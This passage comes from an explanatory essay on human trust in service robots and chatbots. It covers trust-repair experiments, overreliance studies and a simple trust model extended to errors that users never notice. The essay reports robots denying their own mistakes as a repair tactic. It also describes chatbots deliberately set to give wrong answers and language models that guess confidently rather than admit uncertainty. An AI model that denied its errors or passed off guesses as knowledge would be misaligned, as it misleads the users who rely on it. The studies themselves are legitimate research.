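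A questionnaire given only at the end would miss an early dip in trust. The evidence Guo and Yang cite that the timing of errors influences trust includes a 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues, which studied how robot failures affect trust in real time.

Other research suggests that the harm done by an early mistake depends on the conversation around it. *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) reports Gompei and Umemuro's (2015) finding that speech errors early in a conversation might make a robot seem less sincere, while later ones might make it seem more familiar. But *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, a review of work with Aldebaran's small humanoid, mentions a study in which the robot may have recovered sooner from errors made during warm-up chat. The two findings may be compatible if warm-up chat matters little to the user. Mishearing a customer's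 name, for example, is a smaller error than mishearing an allergy, even if both happen in the first minute.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Trust repair is what a machine or its operator does to restore trust after a failure. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan have tested the main spoken forms of trust repair in a virtual warehouse. A robot picks ten boxes, and the participant checks whether each serial number matches the one on a screen. The robot brings the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts, and it uses the same kind of repair after each mistake.

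The table gives the robot's wording and the earlier evidence on each repair, both from Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*.

| Repair | What the robot said | Findings of earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | Worked in three, made no difference in three, did harm in one |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number" | Worked in one, failed in three, mixed in one |
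| Denial | It had picked the right box, so something else must have gone wrong | Worked in one, failed in one; in another, failed to restore trust in the robot's competence and harmed trust in its integrity |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | In one, worked only together with an explanation; in another, restored only the robot's apparent goodwill |

In that paper's own experiment, with 100 people, the repairs significantly affected trust only after the second of three mistakes. The participants were split into five groups of about 20, including one whose robot stayed silent, so the experiment could easily have missed real effects after the other two mistakes.

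Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a larger experiment with 240 participants. After three mistakes, no attempt to repair trust had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), an article about the study, Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". That goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the result doesn't show whether the repairs worked at first and then wore off, or never fully worked. The researchers also chose the number three when they designed the experiment, so the limit could be two mistakes or five.

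Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, fixed this weakness by asking 400 people about their trust before and after each mistake. Trust fell less after the second mistake than after the first, which is what the Beta model predicts as experience accumulates. Participants had also rated beforehand how strongly they believed the robot could have experiences such as fear or joy. Apologies worked better on people who believed this more strongly. For each extra point on that scale, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable when the robot apologised, compared with 0.15 points when it said nothing. Promises showed no such pattern. Esterwood and Robert report that denials also work better on people who credit the robot with feelings, but the effect of this belief was not significantly stronger for denials than for silence.

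How well an apology works therefore seems to depend partly on how much people anthropomorphise the robot. But making a robot look more human does not reliably help. Esterwood reports that in another of his studies, people saw a humanlike robot as having less integrity than a machinelike one when both apologised, denied the mistake or promised to do better.

The stakes in the warehouse were low. In the experiment with 400 people, participants gained a point for catching a wrong box, just as they did for approving a right one, so a mistake by the robot hurt their score only if they failed to notice it. A customer who has missed a train because of a robot may be less willing to accept an apology.

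A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert gives the best overall estimate of how well robots can repair trust. It pools 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compares each repair strategy with saying nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

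Studies still disagree about how a robot can repair trust, especially about denials. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justifying a mistake, promising to improve and denying the mistake all repaired trust in a game. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. A denial presumably works best when the user can't check it. In the warehouse, participants could see that the robot was wrong because the serial numbers were on the screen.

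*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used a simpler form of trust repair. At its 55 percent success rate, the restaurant robot would break a promise to get the next order right almost half the time.

A robot's apology probably works better if the robot accepts the blame. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes research in which an apology that blamed the robot restored more trust after a failure of competence than one that blamed something else. For example, a robot could accept the blame by saying that it should have asked another question, rather than that the customer's question was ambiguous.

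A successful repair is not always desirable. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot can't get better at a task, an effective apology may lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The same apology can correct one customer's undertrust or make another trust the robot too much, depending on where their trust would otherwise settle. Suppose apologies make customers give each of the restaurant robot's failures a weight of 1 instead of 3. Their long-run trust rises from 0.29 to 0.55, which matches the robot's reliability. If the apologies are so effective that each failure has a weight of only 0.5, trust settles at 0.71, which is too high.

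### Putting the mistake right

Some explanations give the user a reason to expect fewer failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a script in which a robot says that a smudge on its cameras caused the failure and that staff have cleaned the lens. If this is true, the robot has become more reliable, and the customer should trust it more. The study's combined apology and promise gives no such information.

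A robot can also try to complete the task another way. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, gave 162 people written scenarios in which a household robot couldn't do what its user asked. In one, the user wanted the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else had told the robot to keep the counter clear for painting, so it put them on the table. People trusted the robot more when it found an alternative and explained itself than when it did neither. Every version with an alternative also included an explanation, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

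The bottle experiment gives clearer evidence that finishing the job helps. A video in which the robot failed and then succeeded, without apologising or explaining, improved participants' bets about as much as a video with no failure. The researchers found no significant difference between the six versions that ended in success, but the gain after a fumble was small, and a larger study might find a difference.

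Robots often fail to detect their own mistakes. In a second round of the restaurant trial, Terashima and colleagues gave customers a tablet with a single button to press when something went wrong, so they did not have to explain the problem. A language model then used the order and a list of the robot's actions so far to identify the likely mistake and plan a correction. The robot completed 43 of 50 orders correctly (86 percent), compared with 55 percent in the first round.

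The button accounts for only about half of the improvement. Customers pressed it eight times, and these corrections produced eight of the 43 successes. The robot got the other 35 of the 50 orders right without help. That is 70 percent, 15 points better than in the first round, but with so few orders the difference could easily be chance. The remaining seven orders stayed wrong, partly because some customers did not notice the mistake.

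Customers in the second round also reported less anxiety about the robot's behaviour, 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1 in the first, although most of them never used the button. Terashima and colleagues suggest that merely being able to intervene reassured people. The better service may have helped too. The two rounds had different customers, and only 36 people answered the questionnaire in each.

In the Beta model, long-run trust depends on whether customers count a corrected order as a success or a failure. With the weights in the example, it is 0.67 if they count it as a success and 0.44 if they count it as a failure. The bottle experiment suggests that people are inclined to count it as a success, at least when the robot corrects itself without their help.

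If the robot can't put the mistake right, the operator can compensate the customer. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly let them down. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. But Mirnig and colleagues report that in an older online survey on service robots, a refund made people more satisfied with the service but left them hesitant to use the robot again, whereas an apology or a choice of alternatives made them more willing to return. A refund makes up for the last mistake but gives the customer no reason to expect a better result next time.

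### Liking a robot that fails

In some experiments, people liked a robot more when it made mistakes. Mirnig and colleagues had people talk to a NAO robot, which asked them ten questions and then gave them ten small tasks with Lego bricks. The robot worked perfectly for some participants and made eight deliberate errors with others. Four of the errors were technical failures and four broke social conventions. In an earlier example of a broken convention, a robot bartender signalled that it had understood an order and then asked for it again.

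Participants liked the faulty NAO robot significantly more than the perfect one. The researchers had expected this because of the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that a competent person can become more attractive after a blunder. They had also expected the errors to make NAO seem more human and less intelligent, but neither rating changed significantly. If the mistakes did not make NAO seem more human, the pratfall effect is a less clear explanation for why people liked it more.

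The experiment measured how likeable, humanlike and intelligent participants found the robot, but not how much they trusted it. They had nothing to lose if it made a mistake with the Lego. Each session took about 12 minutes, and participants often laughed at the robot's errors. People are much less likely to laugh when a robot at an airport check-in desk gets a question wrong.

Mirnig and colleagues describe a study by Ragni and colleagues (2016) in which people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made errors, people rated it less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, but enjoyed the interaction more. This result may suit an operator that wants a robot to entertain people in a queue, but it is a problem for one that wants customers to follow the robot's directions.

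Good manners don't seem to make up for errors in practical tasks either. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) had 59 engineering students work with either a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes or a mobile robot that visited rooms to find letters. Each student tried four versions of their robot: polite and correct, polite and faulty, strict and correct, and strict and faulty. The polite versions greeted the student and offered choices, while the strict ones only gave instructions. Students rated their enjoyment, satisfaction and trust after each version. They preferred the correct and polite robot, but rated a correct and strict one above a polite one that made mistakes.

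The comparison was somewhat unfair because the polite robot's mistakes were more obvious. A student would press the button for a black cube and get a red one, or choose the green room and watch the robot drive to the red one. The strict robot offered no choices, so its mistake was to fetch the cubes or visit the rooms in the wrong order. Offering a choice and then ignoring it may annoy people more than never offering one. A shop robot that asks customers what they want runs the same risk whenever it mishears the answer.

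## When people rely on a robot too much

A failure usually lowers trust in a robot, and some customers never return after one. But in several experiments, people kept following a robot right after seeing it make a mistake, or gave up a correct answer because a robot disagreed. This is overreliance, the opposite error to disuse.

### A staged fire

The best-known example is an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The 26 participants were paid $10 and did not know there would be an emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room. It took 13 of them straight there and the other 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling before reaching the right one. In the conference room, the participants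 filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette says in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

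Afterwards the volunteers said they had trusted the robot. They had concentrated on it, and few had noticed the exit sign, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a slide presentation by Wagner, a member of the team. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several volunteers said the robot's lit-up sign had made it seem more legitimate.

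The team tested worse failures with another 16 people. For some, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it when the alarm went off. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the dark room.

These six people are the best evidence of overreliance in the experiment, because the robot was plainly sending them the wrong way. In the main version, the robot pointed to a real exit, and the smoke in the hallway was a good reason not to go back that way. Following it was surprising given its record, but wasn't clearly a mistake. All 13 people whose robot had got lost earlier still followed it, but with so small a group, the true share who would do so could be as low as 75 percent. And because everyone followed,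 we can't tell how much, if at all, the earlier mistake lowered their trust.

### Stated trust and actual use

People can lose trust in a robot and still do what it asks. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people met a home companion robot that either behaved correctly or showed faults. It then made unusual requests, such as throwing away someone's letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to whether they complied. However, Booth and colleagues note that people were less willing to do things they could not undo.

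Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, measured trust in robot guides and use of them in an online game. Players had to escape two mazes and could choose a robot guide before each one. In one experiment, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, the maze was a building in an emergency, and players "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a very long route or stopped in the wrong place.

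The table covers the 60 players in each experiment who had a bad guide in the first maze, and gives their choices and answers for the second.

| After a bad guide | Money at stake | Mock emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again and said they trusted it | 22 | 21 |
| Used the robot again but did not say they trusted it | 20 | 10 |
| Did not use it but said they trusted it | 2 | 1 |
| Did not use it and did not say they trusted it | 16 | 28 |

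With money at stake, 42 of the 60 people used the robot again, but 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. Twelve of the 20 gave curiosity as their reason. An operator who counted only how often people used the robot would have mistaken their curiosity for trust. In the mock emergency, curiosity mattered less, and what people said matched what they did more closely. Of the 60 people who had a bad guide, only 31 used it again, compared with 29 of the 30 who had a good one.

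The pilot studies for this experiment show that people can rely on a robot for a long time when its failure is hard to recognise. One robot searched the whole maze except the part with the exit, then started again, and some players followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another got stuck against a wall, and players did not realise that it had failed. The researchers dropped both failures from the final experiment, so its results describe how people react to fairly noticeable errors. Customers may well keep trusting a robot for longer when its errors are subtle.

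### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested a different kind of trust by placing a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. The robot asked passers-by to let it in or out. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had invented. Signs on the doors told residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

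| What the robot asked | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To be let in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To be let in with cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies made people on their own about four times as likely to let the robot in. Students who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while nearly everyone who met the one with cookies thought it was delivering them. Most groups let the robot in either way. The researchers suggest that people in a group may have felt reassured by each other and kept their doubts to themselves.

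In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers suggest that students may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had staff and a security guard. Or some students may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked them afterwards whether they had had any concerns. People who mentioned a bomb were more likely to help than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

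Some of this may not be overtrust. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, because the robot could not prove that it was allowed in. But the students trusted the robot only to be harmless. They were not relying on it to do anything for them, as a customer does when asking a shop robot where the shoes are. They may also have let it in out of politeness or curiosity, and one student did so solely to share the video on Snapchat.

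The problem also occurs with human strangers. Booth and colleagues cite a government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the plain robot got in far less often when it approached people who were alone than the agents did with airport staff. A fair test would have sent a human stranger with a box of cookies to the same doors as the robot.

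### Giving up a correct answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether to believe a robot or their own memory. In a simulated drone mission, players briefly saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot partner agreed or disagreed, and players could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but its answers were random, and players never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

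| | Experiment in the laboratory | Experiment online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Players' first answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, online players answered less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. Their first answers were usually right, so changing them usually made them wrong.

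It makes sense for a player to change an answer when the robot is more likely to be right. Suppose a player is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the player would expect the robot to be right in 78% of their disagreements, and so should give way every time. The robot was actually right in only 28% of them, because its answers were random. The players' mistake was therefore mainly to overestimate the robot's accuracy. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and deferring is sensible for people who believe that.

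A humanlike body made little difference. In the laboratory, players were no more likely to give way to a life-sized robot in the room than to the same robot projected on a screen. Online, they changed 68 percent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, 69 percent when a talking machine with no human shape did, and 65 percent when the machine gave its verdicts in a text box. A human shape may raise customers' expectations of a robot in a shop, but people evidently overrely on machines without one.

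### Objections to the experiments

Volunteers in the fire experiment may have trusted the university rather than the robot. A student in a campus building can reasonably assume that researchers will not lead anyone into a fire, and one maze player said they trusted the programmers, not the robot. The fire experiment can't rule this out. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports the team's explanation that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency, but that authority could have come from the experimenters.

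In the study by Holbrook and colleagues, players who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, so they seem to have believed it was competent rather than simply obeyed it. But they may have thought so because a university had given it to them as a partner, and people would not expect a research laboratory to supply a partner that answers at random. The dormitory study avoids this problem because the students did not know they were in an experiment until it was over.

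Volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was staged, and so seen no risk in following the robot. Realism scores in Wagner's slides were low, although the volunteers did report more confusion. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) acknowledges that a convincing false emergency is hard to create, because people know they are taking part in research and researchers must not put them in danger.

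Yet knowing that the danger isn't real isn't enough to make people follow a bad guide. The maze players were probably sitting safely at home, and about half of them abandoned the robot after one failure in the mock emergency. However, the game asked them whether they wanted to use the robot, whereas the robot in the mock fire was already telling the volunteers where to go. Robinette and colleagues say they can't determine which setting is closer to a real emergency.

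A lack of other guidance could also explain some of the results. The drone players had only a faint memory to check the robot's answer against. The fire volunteers could have followed the exit signs or gone back the way they came in, but signs are little help to people who don't notice them. Wagner describes an online experiment that tested this explanation by adding a crowd. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, with or without making mistakes, and later offered to lead them to an exit on the right. Some participants saw a crowd running to the left.

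| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% followed the robot | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

The earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when there was nobody else to follow, and by at least 33 points when there was. People seem to hold a failure against a robot mainly when they have an alternative. This pattern appeared only when the robot went with them to the exit. When one robot just pointed them towards the next, only 27 percent followed its directions even without a mistake or a crowd, and almost nobody did when there was a crowd.

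Wagner also says, without giving figures, that physical experiments to check the team's simulations have had mixed results. The evidence that people will follow a robot out of a fire whatever it has done before therefore still comes mostly from the original 26 volunteers. A repeat would need more people and a third group guided by a human stranger who had also got lost.

### Why people both overrely on robots and abandon them

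The crowd experiment suggests how both can be true. People compare the robot with whatever else they could do:

advantage of relying on the robot = trust in the robot − expected success without it

In the Beta model's worked example, one failure lowers a customer's trust in a robot from 0.80 to 0.62. Suppose she is in a shop and rates asking a member of staff at 0.70 on the same scale, allowing for the queue. She uses the robot before the failure and stops using it afterwards. If she is instead in a smoky building and thinks she has an even chance of finding the way out alone, she still follows the robot after the same drop in trust, because 0.62 is higher than 0.50. If the robot is right only 30% of the time, she is overrelying on it, even though she noticed the failure and lowered her trust.

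The table compares the conditions in the fire experiment with those that a typical shop robot faces.

| Condition | Guide robot in the fire experiment | Robot in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Apparent danger to life | Usually a few minutes or a small purchase |
| Time pressure | High | Usually low |
| Cost of checking | Trying another exit, perhaps through smoke | Asking staff or reading a sign |
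| Apparent authority | Emergency sign, lights and pointing arms | Often a childlike greeter |
| Chance to walk away | Only by finding another way out | Nearly always |

The effect of the stakes on trust is the least certain. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper, suggests that feeling real danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. In the maze game, higher stakes had the opposite effect. About 85 percent of players chose the robot at the start when playing for money, compared with 70 percent in the mock emergency, and many who refused did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The two experiments also used different robots and time limits, so the stakes may not be the whole explanation. Pretend danger might make people think harder about the choice, which they may be less able to do in a real alarm.

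People probably over-rely on a robot more when they are short of time and its advice is hard to check. Someone who has a minute to get out of a building can't try two exits and compare them. A shop customer who doubts a robot's directions can usually look for a sign, though some other answers, such as the deadline for returns, take more effort to check.

A robot's authority depends partly on its design. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act like authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, and that designers avoid childish or overly commercial designs. Pepper has a childlike voice and often worked as an advertisement. These traits may have kept customers from trusting it too much, while also making it easy to ignore. The cookie box in the dormitory suggests that people can trust a robot without ordinary authority if it has an obvious reason to be there.

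Whether people can walk away also affects what researchers and operators observe. Holbrook's players had to respond to the robot in all 12 rounds, so they could overrely on it every time it disagreed with them. A shop customer can leave after one bad answer, and then has no further chance to overrely. Experiments that keep people with a robot will therefore tend to find overreliance, and businesses whose customers can leave will tend to find disuse, even if people are equally trusting in both settings.

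### Shops and hotels

There is very little evidence that people rely too much on robots in shops and hotels, and none of these experiments took place in either. The closest, the dormitory study, tested whether people would let a robot through a door, not whether they believed what it said. In the mock restaurant where customers could press a button to report a mistake, some did not notice that their order was wrong, but this shows only that they missed an error, in a trial with few customers. At Ittokai and the Henn na Hotel, staff and guests reportedly noticed the robots' limits quickly.

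Operators' records will contain many more examples of robots that people gave up on than of robots that people believed when they shouldn't have, even if overreliance is common. A guest who gets no answer from a robot complains at the desk, but one who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain yet. If he misses a train the next morning, he may blame the timetable rather than the robot.

Researchers could test directly whether people rely on a shop robot too much. The robot could tell some customers that an item is on the left when a clearly visible sign points to the right, and an observer could count how many go left. An employee would give other customers the same wrong directions. If customers followed the employee as often as the robot, the mistake would have more to do with how people treat directions in shops than with robots.

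## Why errors by conversational assistants often leave trust intact

A shop robot that freezes or mishears a customer has visibly failed, but a conversational assistant's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant how heavy her hand luggage can be, and it answers 10 kilograms when the limit is 8. Unless someone weighs the bag at the gate, she goes on thinking the assistant helped her, and asks it again before her next trip.

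A robot can make an error that is easy to miss, such as fluently sending people to the wrong floor, and an assistant can make an obvious one, such as writing a program that doesn't run. But the robot failures that operators complained about mostly interrupted the service, so they were easy to notice. An assistant's errors are harder to spot because people often ask it about things they don't know.

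### Adding a detection rate

The Beta model assumes that users always find out whether the machine succeeded or failed. Dropping that assumption takes one more number, the detection rate *d*, which is the share of the machine's errors that the user notices. An unnoticed error looks like a success, so the extended model counts it as one. If the machine's reliability is *r*, the share of all answers that the user sees fail is:

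n = (1 − r) × d

Trust then settles at:

long-run trust = (1 − n)s / ((1 − n)s + nf)

Here *s* and *f* are still the weights of a success and a failure. When *d* is 1, this is the same formula as before.

An assistant might get 80 answers in 100 right, while its user counts each failure three times as heavily as a success. If she notices all 20 errors, her trust settles at 80 / (80 + 60), or 0.57. If she notices only four, she counts the other 16 as successes, and her trust settles at 96 / (96 + 12), or 0.89. These values are invented to illustrate how the same assistant can end up with far too little trust or somewhat too much, depending on how many errors the user notices.

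Weighing failures heavily pushes trust below the assistant's reliability, while missing failures pushes it up. The two effects cancel out when:

d = 1 / (1 + r(f/s − 1))

In the example this is about 38 percent, so a user who notices a smaller share of the errors will overtrust the assistant. For a user who weighs successes and failures equally, the formula gives 100 percent, so missing any error leads to overtrust.

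The table gives long-run trust when failures weigh three times as much as successes.

| Reliability | All errors noticed | Half noticed | One in five noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

An assistant that is right 55 percent of the time but whose errors mostly go unnoticed ends up with slightly more trust (0.77) than a robot that is right 90 percent of the time but makes its errors visibly (0.75).

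Improving an assistant can also turn undertrust into overtrust. Suppose the user notices ten of the 20 errors, so her trust is 0.75. The developer then fixes seven of the errors she would have noticed and none of the others. Reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.87, but trust rises to 0.92. Developers who work from users' complaints are likely to fix mostly the errors that users notice.

### What the model assumes, and what would refute it

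The extended model assumes that people notice an error at once or never. But the airline customer might notice the error two weeks later, and then wonder whether the assistant's earlier answers were wrong too. The model also gives every error the same chance of detection, leaves out what people hear from friends or the news, and assumes that people never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. Some of the evidence on undertrust shows that this last assumption matters a great deal.

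Researchers could test the model by giving three groups the same assistant, with the same wrong answers, for several weeks. They would tell one group about all of the assistant's errors, another about a fifth of them and the third about none. If the model is right, the third group should end up trusting the assistant most. Equal trust across the groups would refute the model, because it would mean that noticing errors does not drive trust. The studies that follow measured parts of this process, but none was a full test of the model.

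### How often people notice a wrong answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge answers from three language models. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered the multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered the trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right.

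A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. The researchers used this probability as a measure of the model's internal confidence and compared it with the estimates of people who read the model's ordinary explanations. For each, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence gave 75 to 78 percent, while people's estimates gave 59 to 60 percent. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

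Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when an explanation included the words "I am not sure", so changing the wording is a possible remedy. The three models are old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. However, Steyvers and colleagues found much the same weakness in readers with all three models, so a better model may not fix it.

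Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong on purpose. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

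Their first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 238 of whom had access to the chatbot. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones.

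The 79.8 percent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect when they did open it was probably larger.

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave measured confidence after every puzzle and found no significant difference between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. This is the most direct evidence that a wrong answer can read just like a right one. But people were rating their own answers, and the researchers measured trust in AI only once,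 after the puzzles, so the experiments don't show how trust in the chatbot changed from one answer to the next.

Shaw and Nave, both at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender". An article from Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the option to stop thinking about any question, at any moment, as new. A lobby robot never offered that option, because it could answer only a few kinds of question and people could use it only in the lobby.

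### Estimating the detection rate

These experiments allow a rough estimate of *d*, if rejecting a wrong answer counts as noticing the error. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people changed 18 percent of the models' answers, and 61 percent of the answers they changed had been wrong. Since the models were wrong about half the time, people rejected about 22 percent of the wrong answers.

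| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, multiple choice | about 22% | about 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20% | 7% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no feedback or bonus | 20% | 12% |
| Third experiment, feedback and bonus | 42% | 8% |

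Most of the estimates are between 20 and 28 percent, close to the one in five in the worked example and below the 38 percent at which the two effects balance. They are approximate because someone can suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it for a bad reason. The tasks were also unusually hard, so people may notice more errors in everyday use.

The last row comes from an online experiment with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the other participants did, yet they also followed more of the right ones. The Beta model can't explain this, because it reduces trust to a single number. Under the model, a user who notices several errors should trust every answer less, right or wrong, but these people became more selective.

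The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. People who received both also did better on a puzzle without the chatbot, which 64 percent of them solved, compared with 42 percent of the others. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by a similar proportion in the two groups, 29 and 28 percent. The money and feedback may therefore have made people think harder in general, without protecting them from the chatbot's errors in particular.

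### When people do see the errors

An older experiment shows what can happen when users learn about every error. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how quickly trust recovers after a system has been confidently wrong. They simulated an AI system that answered 60 questions and gave a confidence figure with each answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then saw the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

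Normally the system was right 70 percent of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide. One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers in a row, each given with at least 70 percent confidence, and then 45 more normal ones. This group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89 percent in a control group that saw only normal answers.

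After the five errors, the system was as good as before, but the group that had seen them trusted it too little and earned only 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of errors, a single confident error had no statistically clear effect on later bets. After five, people were still betting only 5.3 cents in the last 20 questions, while the control group was betting 6.8.

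Trust recovered more slowly than the Beta model predicts. With the starting values and weights of the optimistic customer in the earlier example, the gap in trust between the two groups would be 18 points just after the five errors and only 6 at the end. However, bets don't measure only trust, since participants could also bet that the system was wrong. A small bet shows that they doubted their own ability to tell when the system was right.

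In this game, five confident errors that people saw had a lasting effect. In the puzzle experiment, people faced an average of three or four wrong answers out of seven and were still more confident than people working alone. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect this contrast if trust depends on whether people notice errors.

### How often different models guess

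How much users overtrust an assistant also depends on how often it is wrong, which varies widely between models. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in six subject areas, including law, health and software engineering. A model can answer or say that it doesn't know. The test's page, *AA-Omniscience*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In effect, this is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

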